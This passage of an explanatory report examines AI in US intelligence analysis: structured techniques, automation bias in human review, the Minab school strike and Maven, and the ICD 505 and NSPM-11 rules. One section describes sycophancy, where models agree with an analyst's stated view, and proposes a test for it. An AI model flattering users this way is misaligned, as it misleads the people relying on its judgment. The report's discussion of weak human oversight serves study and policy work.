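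A larger experiment also found no benefit from ACH. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Some used ACH software that calculated the scores for them, and the rest used no particular technique. The ACH group's probabilities were no more logically consistent than the other group's, and its members tended to treat evidence that favoured neither explanation as if it favoured one. The study did not measure whether the probabilities were accurate.

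Karvetski and Mandel describe another experiment in which ACH users tended to count two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. An analyst using the matrix might give two rows to the port clerk who told the same story to two intelligence services.

The evidence on structured techniques in general is more mixed. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a report by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organisation RAND, cites a study from 2000 in which structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of two experiments. The report also examines a small sample of American intelligence papers, in which the minority that used structured techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes. But the analysts who chose the techniques may have been more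 open-minded to begin with, and covering more outcomes doesn't make the main judgment more accurate. The report also cites academic studies in which devil's advocacy sometimes made people more confident in the view they already preferred.

A company that sells software for automating ACH would have to show that people reach better conclusions with the software than without it before claiming that it improves their judgments. Showing that the software follows the steps of ACH would not be enough to support that claim.

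### The case that AI helps

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that AI makes testing a conclusion against rival explanations "both more important and more achievable". This testing used to take a lot of time and labour, but the article says AI tools can now do it "at scale". It also calls for standards across the intelligence community on how analysts use these tools.

In unclassified interviews, almost everyone told Artner and colleagues that many analysts considered structured techniques too slow, especially when deadlines were short. A model could list 30 explanations for the centrifuge shipment in less than a minute, including a vaccine factory, a dairy and customs fraud. An analyst might then reject 28 of them in 15 minutes, leaving two worth investigating. This fits Heuer's advice to collect many ideas before judging any, because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities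 and their first ideas are usually the most common ones.

Software can also check every item of evidence against every explanation. In the British experiment, eight of the 25 untrained analysts overlooked at least one of the 12 pieces of evidence, and only one of the 25 trained analysts applied the scoring rule consistently. Across both groups, four of the five people who scored consistently chose the right tribe, compared with nine of the 29 who did not. Five people are too few to prove much, but a program could apply the rule consistently. It would apply a bad rule just as consistently, so an agency would need to choose the rule carefully.

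The last advantage is that a supervisor can ask a model for the best case against the office's view, so no analyst has to risk their career or their standing with colleagues by writing it. An analyst who has seen a director remove officials after an unwelcome assessment may prefer to keep quiet.

Asking for dissent can also serve a political purpose. In 1976, outside experts formed three B teams to challenge the intelligence community's views on Soviet forces. According to Marchio, the teams on air defences and missile accuracy worked constructively, but the third, on Soviet objectives, produced a long polemic that was promptly leaked. Today, an official who dislikes a conclusion could get a polished alternative from a chatbot in an afternoon, which is another reason to keep a record of the prompts.

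### The case that AI narrows thought

Pfaff (2026) argues in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a research note in the CIA's journal, that generative AI has become "a co-author of analytic reasoning". Pfaff, who works at the National Intelligence University, is particularly concerned about its influence early on, when analysts define the problem and decide which approaches to consider. The model may steer them towards mainstream interpretations. It can also produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, which a busy analyst may accept uncritically. Junior analysts could lose some of the discussions with mentors that teach them to think of alternatives themselves.

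AI could give each analyst more explanations to consider while reducing the number considered across the office. Suppose ten analysts each think of three explanations for the shipment. Two are obvious and occur to everyone, while the third is different for each person, so the office has 12 explanations. If all ten instead ask the same model and receive the same six explanations, each analyst has three more than before, but the office has only those six. If they wrote their own lists before asking the model, the office would keep all 12 and might gain a few.

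The usual quality reviews could easily miss this loss, because each of the ten analysts' papers would look better than before. Artner and colleagues found that these reviews generally examined individual products rather than an agency's whole body of work on a subject.

Pfaff also argues that AI cannot generate new knowledge. That claim is doubtful, but the argument about convergence doesn't depend on it. An explanation only has to be new to the analyst to be useful, and even an inventive model could narrow an office's thinking if everyone used it the same way.

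Neither Pfaff nor The Cipher Brief's article reports an experiment comparing analysts who used AI with analysts who did not. The effects they describe are both plausible and could occur in the same office. An agency could find out which is larger by giving the same past cases to similar teams, some with AI and some without, and counting how many distinct explanations each team produced and how often these included the correct one.

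Models may also narrow the range of explanations by agreeing with the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Training on people's ratings can encourage it, because people often prefer answers that support their views. An analyst who writes "I'm fairly sure this is for enrichment, but what else could it be?" may get a few weak alternatives and some reassurance.

A supervisor can test whether the analyst's opinion sways the model by running the same evidence through it twice, once with a note that the analyst suspects enrichment and once with a note that they suspect a hospital order. If the model puts the chance of enrichment at 70 percent the first time and 40 percent the second, much of its answer is coming from the analyst. It would be safer to leave the analyst's opinion out of the prompt until the model has given its own list of explanations.

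### Would three models be better than one?

Pfaff recommends using several AI models together with human judgment, so that the models do not all lead analysts to the same answer. This works less well if the models miss the same things.

Suppose each of three models leaves out the correct explanation in 20 percent of cases. If their failures were independent, all three would leave it out in only 0.8 percent of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But suppose that in 15 percent of cases they all fail for a shared reason, such as a gap in the public text used to train them. Each model would then reach its 20 percent total by failing independently in about 6 percent of the remaining cases. All three would leave out the correct explanation in just over 15 percent of cases, and adding a fourth or fifth model would hardly reduce that.

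An agency could test whether models fail on the same cases by running them on old cases with known answers. If each of three models fails on 20 cases out of 100 and their failures are independent, all three should fail together on about one case. If they fail together on 15, agreement among the three provides little more assurance than one model's answer.

Models from different companies may share a lot of training text, and developers sometimes train one model on another's output. The agency may make the models even less independent by giving them all the same search results. If the search program has missed the hospital's purchase order, all three models will lack it. Giving one model different documents, or asking a colleague who has not read the file, may provide a more independent judgment than buying another model.

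A majority vote would be a bad way to choose among the models' explanations, although forecasters often do well by averaging. If two models suggest enrichment and one suggests a hospital order, a vote would discard the only alternative to enrichment. The analyst should see all the explanations and check the unusual one against the evidence.

### How to recognise a decorative alternative

A draft might say, "Alternatively, the equipment may have a civilian purpose, but we judge this unlikely." This acknowledges another possibility but is too vague for a reader to use. A more useful version would say that the main alternative is a hospital order, that this assumes the health ministry's public tender is genuine, and that its probability is about 35 percent. It would also say that, if this alternative is right, technicians would be expected to install the machines in hospitals within two months.

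ODNI's list of assumptions, likelihood, implications and indicators is a good starting point for a reviewer, but a language model can fill in all four convincingly. The reviewer therefore needs to check whether the details help distinguish one explanation from the others. An indicator such as "further imports of medical equipment" is useless if the country would import medical equipment whichever explanation were true. The reviewer can test the evidence in the same way, as in the matrix, by asking whether the analyst would expect to see it more under one explanation than under the others.

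The probabilities in a report may also show that explanations were not compared properly. For example, it might give enrichment 75 percent and a hospital order 35 percent, which add up to 110 percent even though at most one can be true. Karvetski and Mandel report that this kind of error was more common among analysts who used ACH than among those who did not, so using a matrix does not guarantee consistent probabilities.

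A reviewer can also ask which explanations the analyst rejected and why. If the model generated a strong alternative but the draft includes only a weak one, the reviewer can see this in the saved conversation. The analyst should be able to defend the alternative for a few minutes without reading from the screen, and to name the strongest evidence against the main judgment.

The last check is whether anyone acted on the alternative explanation. If analysts really think there is a 35 percent chance that the centrifuges are for hospitals, they should have asked collectors to look for the machines in hospitals, and someone should have put the two-month deadline on a calendar.

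## Can human reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes?

In ICD 505, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) makes intelligence personnel "responsible and accountable" for the analysis, decisions and outcomes they produce with AI's help. Staff must also "be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace" an AI system's findings "when appropriate".

The clause on rejecting findings allows analysts to reject a finding but doesn't require them to, so an agency can satisfy it even if nobody looked at the finding closely. ODNI does not define "when appropriate", so a manager with a deadline has some room to decide that a challenge can wait. The clause on responsibility specifies who is accountable for a mistake, which may make people more careful but doesn't help them notice the mistake.

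To catch an error, a reviewer needs enough time, access to the evidence, the right skills and the authority to stop a report. In the invented centrifuge case, a supervisor with ten minutes can read the draft but probably not the email and cargo list behind it. More time won't help if the supervisor can't open the email, or if the software never retrieved the hospital's purchase order. An article on Lawfare warns that an AI system may select, rank or frame information wrongly before the analyst sees the underlying material. The reviewer also has to open the cited documents, because a real source may not support the sentence that cites it.

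ODNI requires agency heads to ensure that their staff have basic AI skills. Those skills would help a supervisor remember that AI output can include fabricated information. But if a report relied on a translation of a shipping agent's words, only a reviewer who knew the agent's language would see that the word translated as "centrifuge" was ambiguous. That reviewer must also be able to hold the report back without damaging their career. Overruling a correct machine leaves a record of the reviewer's bad call, whereas a reviewer who approves a wrong answer can at least point out that the software gave the same one.

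### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An analyst may act on a message that the software flagged by mistake, or ignore a suspicious message because the software did not flag it. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both over-reliance on AI and distrust of it, using a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants received advice from a human or an AI system and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled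 off among those who knew the most. A short AI course could therefore make some analysts too trusting, though the participants were members of the public and the task was much simpler than reviewing a written assessment.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) tested a task closer to an analyst's work in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 management consultants. The researchers gave about half of them a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. Solving it required combining figures from a spreadsheet with details from interviews. About 84 percent of the consultants working without AI reached the right answer, compared with about 70 percent of those given GPT-4 alone and about 60 percent of those given GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it.

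Doctors with much more training were also misled. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. These doctors scored about 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others. The average includes three cases with sound advice, so the drop on the other three was probably about twice as large.

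Both experiments measured how people perform when the AI is wrong, and the researchers chose how often that happened, so the results don't show that AI makes professionals worse overall. The consultants worked faster and better with GPT-4 on tasks that suited it. Today's models would also avoid many of the old errors. But a reviewer who has seen 200 good drafts in a row has more reason to trust the next one, and may read it less carefully. None of the participants was an intelligence analyst, and analysts' training in doubting sources might help them catch the AI's mistakes. An agency could test this by repeating the doctors' experiment with its own staff.

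### When the target is rare

When the target is rare, as important intercepts are, most flags are false even if the classifier is very accurate. Suppose an agency searches 1,000,000 online accounts for 100 that belong to people planning attacks, using a classifier that detects 99 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other accounts. It flags 99 targets and 9,999 innocent accounts. An official could still truthfully call the system 99 percent accurate, because it sorts 990,000 of the million accounts correctly.

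Officials can promise that a person will review every flag. At ten minutes each, the 10,098 flags would take one person about 42 working weeks. Suppose the reviewers are very good, and correctly judge 95 percent of the real targets and 95 percent of the innocent accounts. They would judge about 94 real targets and 500 innocent accounts suspicious, so about 84 percent of the accounts that both the machine and a reviewer flagged would be innocent.

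A second reviewer, equally good and working independently, would reduce the list to about 89 real targets and 25 innocent accounts. That is a big improvement, but it depends on the second reviewer not seeing the first one's verdict. The second reviewer would also miss five more real targets, in addition to the one the classifier missed.

Reviewers may not stay that good when nearly everything they see is a false alarm, and only about one in 100 of the agency's flags is real. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did.

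### More items and the same reviewers

Reviewers can miss a larger share of errors when they have more to check, even if errors are not especially rare. Suppose an AI system summarises 1,000 intercepted messages and gets 2 percent of them wrong. Reviewers catch 70 percent of these 20 errors, so 6 pass. The agency then uses the system on 10,000 messages without hiring more reviewers. The system now makes 200 errors, and the hurried reviewers catch only 40 percent of them, so 120 pass, which is 20 times as many as before from ten times as many messages.

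Reviewers with 100 hours in total can spend six minutes on each of 1,000 summaries but only 36 seconds on each of 10,000. In 36 seconds a person can read a summary but can hardly compare it with the original. The CIA's plan to put AI co-workers in all its analytic platforms could create the same time pressure if supervisors receive many more drafts.

A better model would help, but it would have to be much better. If the system summarizes 10,000 messages and reviewers catch 40 percent of its errors, its error rate would have to fall from 2 percent to 0.1 percent for only 6 errors to get past them. With errors that rare, one in every 1,000 summaries, reviewers might well catch fewer than 40 percent.

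The percentages here are invented, and an agency that has never measured its own reviewers would also have to guess. It could measure how many errors they catch by planting some, as airport security agencies do when they project fake images of weapons onto X-ray screens. Suppose the agency secretly puts 50 false statements into the summaries, and reviewers find 20 of them, or 40 percent, along with 80 genuine errors. If the genuine errors were equally hard to spot, the reviewers also caught about 40 percent of those, so there were about 200 and they missed about 120. The agency would need to vary the planted errors so that reviewers did not learn to look only for the planted kind, and remove them before anyone used the summaries.

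### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. A United Nations mission put the death toll at 157 and said there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

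Some of the evidence does not depend on anonymous officials. The school was once part of an Iranian naval base, but satellite images show that a wall had separated the two since 2015 and that the school gained its own entrances at about that time, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had a website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times. The investigative group Bellingcat confirmed the location of a video showing a Tomahawk missile hitting the neighbouring naval base on the same day. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks, according to Just Security, a website on national security law.

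The US military was also using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that shares its origins with NGA's Maven. It brings together intelligence and helps staff plan strikes, and O'Connor reports that it helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This shows that the system was part of the campaign, but not what it contributed to the choice of this building.

Press accounts of the Pentagon's unpublished investigation mostly agree that outdated intelligence was a main cause. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noticed the building's new use in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so commanders never received the information. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times reported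 that the imagery was seven years old.

Accounts of the Iran school strike conflict over AI's role. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people instead, and officials quoted in early coverage thought an AI error was unlikely. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of an American press report from September, states that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

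These versions could all be partly true. If the database listed the school as a naval building, Maven could have recommended it without any fault in the software, and a person could have approved it because the entry looked normal. The IBTimes UK headline "Pentagon Blames AI System" is therefore too simple. The article's summary also lists outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

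Palantir and Anthropic have said little that would settle the matter. According to 凤凰网, Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both that and the officials' account are right, Central Command staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not think it had promised. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive part in the selection. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike.

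David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a human made the final decision. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how good the review was. According to Semafor, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. A second or third reviewer reading the same database entry would probably have made no difference.

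The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. More than 120 House Democrats asked on 12 March whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target, and on 13 July lawmakers demanded the results of the investigation (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters, 2026). *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), an openly partisan account of a Bloomberg story, reports that by October the report had been almost finished for months and would not be released before the 3 November elections. Outsiders therefore do not know how long the reviewers had, which images they saw, or whether anyone objected.

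It is also unclear whether ICD 505's provision that staff can reject AI findings covered this decision. The directive applies to the intelligence community, and Central Command is not one of its 18 organisations. The Defense Intelligence Agency is one of them, and Just Security reports that the preliminary inquiry traced the error to that agency's outdated description of the target. An error made in an agency the directive covers can therefore cause harm through a decision made outside it.

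### Delegating to software

Nobody who reads intelligence checks all of it. A president, for example, does not retranslate an intercept before believing a briefing about it. Policymakers accept this delegation, which Martin describes in the September 2026 issue of the CIA's journal, to reduce uncertainty and gain an advantage over competitors.

If delegation is normal, requiring a person to recheck everything an AI system does may be too demanding, and it would remove most of the benefit of using the system. An analyst could instead rely on software much as a policymaker relies on an analyst, based on its past record, its known weaknesses, and the ability to question it when something looks odd. Software is easier to trust in one respect, because an agency can test a model on thousands of old messages before using it, which it could never do with a new recruit.

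The comparison is weaker in other respects. Analysts know they can lose their jobs for misleading a policymaker. Different analysts also tend to make different mistakes, so a colleague may notice one, whereas a model that misunderstands a Persian technical term could repeat the error in every message that contains it. A vendor's update can immediately make last year's test results out of date. The president who trusts a briefing is partly trusting the linguist and supervisor behind it, so the case for delegating to AI is weaker if AI replaces them too.

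Human analysts also make serious mistakes, as they did in assessing Iraq's weapons. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor recalls that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. The Navy's own inquiry found that the ship's computer system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. In that case the crew would have done better to rely more on the computer.

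A fair test of an AI system therefore compares it with what would happen without it. Suppose that analysts working without software could summarise only 1,000 of the 10,000 messages, and got 3 percent wrong. They would make 30 errors and leave 9,000 messages unread. With software and hurried review, the agency covers all 10,000 messages and makes 120 errors, a rate of 1.2 percent. If one of the 9,000 messages contained a warning of an attack, most people would accept the extra errors. They would be less willing to accept them if each wrong summary could send armed police to somebody's house.

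Slow review can also make intelligence less useful. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* argues that agencies have modernised unevenly, and that tradecraft is now one of the main limits on their performance. Correct intelligence about a missile launcher is of little use to a commander if the launcher drives away during the review. The risk of delay is a good reason to remove pointless approvals and automate simple checks, such as whether a photograph is more than a year old. It is a weaker reason to rush the remaining checks, especially when the target is a building and can't move.

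Two former US officials who spoke to O'Connor disagree somewhat about the main danger. Steven Feldstein, now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, emphasises how little time military operators have to review the intelligence behind a target. Larry Lewis, who advised the government on reducing civilian harm, is less concerned about whether a human or a machine decides than about "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can repeat such errors faster. He also said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them.

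Checking decisions afterwards is a good way to measure how often a system and its reviewers fail, and it suits work such as sorting messages, where an agency can correct most mistakes. But it comes too late to protect people from a mistaken missile strike. Before a strike, the reviewer needs evidence that did not come through the database the system used, such as a new photograph, and enough time to examine it.

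## What rules do US agencies now set for their own AI?

A supervisor who reads one draft at a time may never notice that a translation program gets the same technical term wrong in hundreds of messages, so somebody has to test the program itself before analysts start using it and whenever it changes. US intelligence agencies have had their own rules on AI since 2020, but since June 2026 it has been unclear how many still apply.

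### From principles to prohibited uses

In 2020 ODNI issued six AI ethics principles for the intelligence community and a framework to help staff apply them. Under these broad principles, agencies should respect the law, be transparent and accountable, be objective, keep people at the centre, make systems secure and follow good science. John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence and now head of the CIA, said that agencies could not use such technology "without recognizing and acting on its ethical implications", according to Trajectory Magazine's *The Principles of AI*. The framework consists mainly of questions for staff to ask about a system, and answering them all does not prevent an agency from deploying a poor one.

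Congress gave the principles some legal force in December 2022. The law requires the director to keep the intelligence community's AI policies consistent with them "or any successor guidance", according to the text in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*. A director who wants to depart from the principles must therefore replace them first.

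President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), issued on 24 October 2024, came with a much more specific framework. According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil-liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the framework prohibited some uses of AI, required extra scrutiny of others it called high-impact, and set minimum practices for managing risk. For example, agencies could not track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or issue intelligence analysis based only on AI output without warning readers that it was. High-impact uses included classifying someone as a suspected terrorist and relying on AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence. Agencies could use AI for these purposes only after assessing the risks and testing the system.

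The rule on warnings was still in force when the CIA disclosed its machine-written report in April 2026. If software alone produced that report, and it counted as intelligence analysis, the rule required the CIA to warn its readers, but the public accounts do not mention a warning.

### Putting a translation tool through ICD 505

Avril Haines, Biden's Director of National Intelligence, signed ICD 505 on 17 January 2025, three days before the administration ended and nearly four weeks after Congress's deadline for the intelligence community's AI policies.

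Suppose the NSA wants a language model to translate and summarise intercepted email, including the shipping agent's message in the invented centrifuge case. Under the directive, the NSA's chief AI officer oversees the tool from the start until the agency stops using it. Every agency in the intelligence community has such an officer, and these officers sit on a council under the community's chief AI officer, whom ODNI makes accountable for carrying out the directive.

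The NSA needs a process for deciding whether a model suits a particular task, because a model that summarises news well may do badly with slang in intercepted messages. It must also assess the model's impact, following guidance from ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer. Intercepted email may contain Americans' names, so the NSA needs further guidance on using AI to analyse such material. ICD 505 requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to write this guidance, and the Attorney General's existing guidelines take priority if the two conflict.

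The NSA then records the model in a registry that other agencies can search. If NSA linguists found that the model confused the two kinds of centrifuge, the CIA could check whether it was using the same model. That check depends on what the registry entry contains, which ODNI left for later guidance. Agencies can also keep sensitive models in separate registries.

Once analysts start using the tool, the NSA must keep testing it for unexpected shifts in performance. The agency must give 30 days' notice of a planned change that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. Users must know how to report problems, and the NSA must have a way to receive anonymous complaints "when appropriate".

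ICD 505 also requires audits, but the NSA audits its own tool, and its own staff must be able to verify the results. The directive sets no interval beyond "periodically". Internal auditors have access and technical knowledge that outsiders often lack, but they may find it awkward to fail a tool that their director has praised in public. ODNI's civil liberties officer reports on AI oversight to the Director of National Intelligence at least once a year.

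An agency can also waive a rule for itself. If the NSA, for example, thinks a minimum practice such as a certain test would take too long, the directive lets it issue a waiver without approval from ODNI or anyone else outside the agency. The NSA normally has three days to tell the intelligence community's chief AI officer, who then makes the waiver available to the civil liberties officer. That is soon enough for ODNI to object before a tool is in routine use, but the directive doesn't limit how often the NSA can renew a waiver.

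Some AI is exempt from most or all of these procedures, including unmodified free public tools and products that an agency is only trying out before deciding whether to buy them. Agencies within a larger department can also use the department's software for non-intelligence work, provided the software is not on an intelligence network.

In December 2025 Congress limited agencies' use of the exemption for free public tools. It required the intelligence community's AI policies to apply "to the greatest extent possible" to public models hosted in classified environments, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*. An agency can no longer easily argue that a model on its secret network is exempt because anybody can download it. Most of ICD 505 still doesn't apply when an analyst types a question into a free chatbot on the open web.

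### Rules borrowed from a rescinded memorandum

ICD 505 requires agencies to carry out impact assessments "consistent with" NSM-25 and its framework. It also requires the intelligence community's AI risk framework to incorporate, at a minimum, the use restrictions and risk management practices in those two documents. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not mention ICD 505.

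An agency lawyer could argue the borrowed rules survive. Haines signed the directive under the National Security Act, the 2022 law and an older executive order, so it did not need NSM-25 to be valid. Similarly, if two companies copy a trade association's list of safety checks into their contract, the list still binds them if the association later withdraws it. Trump also told agency heads to update their policies after new guidance comes out, which suggests the old policies continue until then.

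Another lawyer could reply that "associated guidance" must at least include the framework. It might include ICD 505 too, because ODNI wrote that the directive "advances the goals and direction" of NSM-25. It would also be strange for a director's order to preserve restrictions that the president had just abolished as burdensome.

The first argument is convincing for the directive as a whole, since Congress requires policies on much of what it covers. It is much less clear whether the argument holds for the borrowed lists of prohibited and high-impact uses.

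| Rule | Source | Position after NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| A chief AI officer in each agency | Law and ICD 505 | Still required |
| Tracking how well AI performs | Law | Still required |
| Testing standards in proportion to risk | Law | Still required |
| Model registry and labels on AI output | ICD 505 | Apparently still in force |
| Impact assessments | ICD 505, referring to NSM-25 | Unclear what they must contain |
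| Prohibited and high-impact uses | NSM-25's framework, borrowed by ICD 505 | Unclear whether they still apply |

Under the laws in the table, testing standards must include benchmarks for machine translation and object recognition, two of the jobs in which software already makes judgments. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025) requires agencies to track performance, including "lawfulness, and trustworthiness", but doesn't require them to publish what they find.

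ODNI could settle the matter by revising ICD 505, but no revision since NSPM-11 appears to be public. The one known amendment followed Trump's January 2025 orders against diversity programmes. It removed a requirement in the earlier text of ODNI's *ICD 505* that the intelligence community's AI chief consult its head of diversity and inclusion about bias. It kept a reference to Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump had already revoked, so an outdated reference in the directive doesn't prove that ODNI considers the rule around it no longer in force.

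The uncertainty makes the waiver reports hard to interpret. If an agency reports no waivers, it may be following every practice, or its lawyers may have decided there is nothing left to waive. The risk framework is the only part of ICD 505 that applies to free public tools. If the rules it borrowed have lapsed, an analyst's use of a free chatbot may be subject only to other laws, agency policies and whatever ODNI has added to the framework.

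### The four pillars of NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets out Trump's policy in four "pillars". Adoption requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available without delay. Adaptation means using commercial or open-source technology from a range of suppliers where suitable. Assurance requires agencies to test systems and make sure they are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Accountability covers the limits on AI's use and who is responsible for following them.

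The memorandum defines the four technical terms. A reliable system performs as required without failing, while a robust one also copes with unfamiliar conditions. Staff can monitor and correct a controllable system, and can shape a steerable one to pursue the objectives they set. These requirements are sensible, but a steerable model used for intelligence analysis may follow an official's instruction to favour a convenient conclusion.

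Under the fourth pillar, agencies may not use AI to censor speech, build in "ideological bias", or carry out unlawful or unauthorised surveillance. The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, because agencies already had to obey the law. It also does not specify which uses are lawful. A program that ranks a million lawfully collected messages by how suspicious they look could be very intrusive without breaking any law.

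Trump did not define "ideological bias". The ban could stop someone from building a political slant into a model that analysts use. An official could also invoke it against an unwelcome conclusion, much as both sides of the dispute over the Venezuela assessment accused each other of politicising intelligence. Congress's December 2025 provisions on AI testing do not authorise intelligence officials to tell a vendor to make a model favour a viewpoint. This only prevents officials from using those provisions as permission, although ETO AGORA's summary calls it a prohibition.

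"Commanders, directors, and heads of agencies" are responsible for all this. They can halt a system or discipline staff faster than an outside board could. But the president has also ordered them to speed up AI adoption, so they have to judge whether systems are safe while under pressure to adopt them quickly. NSPM-11 sets no penalty for an agency head who misjudges a system's safety.

NSPM-11 also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Presidents routinely include a clause to this effect in such documents. A person wrongly flagged by software would therefore have to find out about the flag and then sue under some other law.

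### What was due in September and October

Much of NSPM-11 consists of orders to write other documents. Those due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, included a governance policy for AI in national security systems, a classified annex, an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and a plan for more computing power and a range for testing AI. A training curriculum, a joint strategy on managing AI risks, and standard methods for testing and evaluating AI were due within 120 days, by 3 October.

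The governance policy matters most because it could replace the lists in Biden's framework. Trump told its drafters to keep it as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21, an Office of Management and Budget memorandum on AI in other government systems. That memorandum defines its own category of high-impact AI, which agencies must test, subject to impact assessments and place under human oversight. The new policy could therefore restore much of what NSPM-11 removed.

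Three months after the deadline, the governance policy does not appear to be public. It may be late, or the government may have issued it without publishing it. A delay would also affect ICD 505, because Trump told agencies to update their own policies only after the new guidance came out.

The people writing the policy are mostly specialists in computer systems. The budget office's director and the Committee on National Security Systems, which Trump re-established in *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, are responsible for it. A member of the National Security Council's staff chairs the committee. Its members are the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence, the budget director and the NSA's director, but technology and security officials act for them. The committee has no seat for a privacy or civil liberties officer, and the officials acting for its members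 are better placed to decide how to protect a model from hackers than what an analyst may use it to infer about a person. They must consult the heads of the relevant intelligence agencies, who could bring in their own privacy staff.

The testing methods don't seem to be public either, but that doesn't mean anyone missed the deadline. The NSA, the Pentagon and ODNI only had to submit them to two White House officials, who review them before any publication "where appropriate". Adversaries could learn from a detailed list of tests, but the government could still publish a summary of whether agencies test for problems such as invented sources, overconfident forecasts and translation errors.

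### Is this a new policy or the old one in fewer words?

The White House's own summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes NSM-25 as an outdated document that burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single vendors. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) similarly describes a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed.

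*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, includes separate essays by two former officials who find less of a break. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who co-wrote the aircraft study of automation bias, sees "more continuity than change" and notes that experts from both parties have long wanted commanders to remain accountable for AI. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the administration is treating speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Both still have doubts. Horowitz mainly questions whether anyone will trust this White House to carry out a policy of accountability.

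EPIC objects that NSPM-11 contains almost nothing about how agencies should protect people's rights. It has no list of prohibited uses, no high-impact category and no minimum practices to replace the ones it removed.

These readings conflict less than they seem to, because Horowitz mainly compares the principles behind the two memorandums, while EPIC compares their instructions to staff. An NSA manager who wanted to send out a machine-written assessment that nobody had edited could find in Biden's framework a requirement for a warning and extra checks for high-impact uses. In NSPM-11, the manager would find that AI must be reliable and that the agency's head is responsible. The labelling rule in ICD 505 probably still applies, but it has exceptions. EPIC is right on this practical point, at least until the governance policy appears.

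EPIC also objects to the phrase "American citizens" in NSPM-11's passages on privacy. Constitutional and privacy protections also cover many noncitizens in the United States. The memorandum cannot take those protections away, and Trump ordered agencies to follow applicable law in implementing it. But engineers who took the phrase literally might, for example, mistakenly build a filter that masks a citizen's name in an intercepted email but leaves a permanent resident's name visible.

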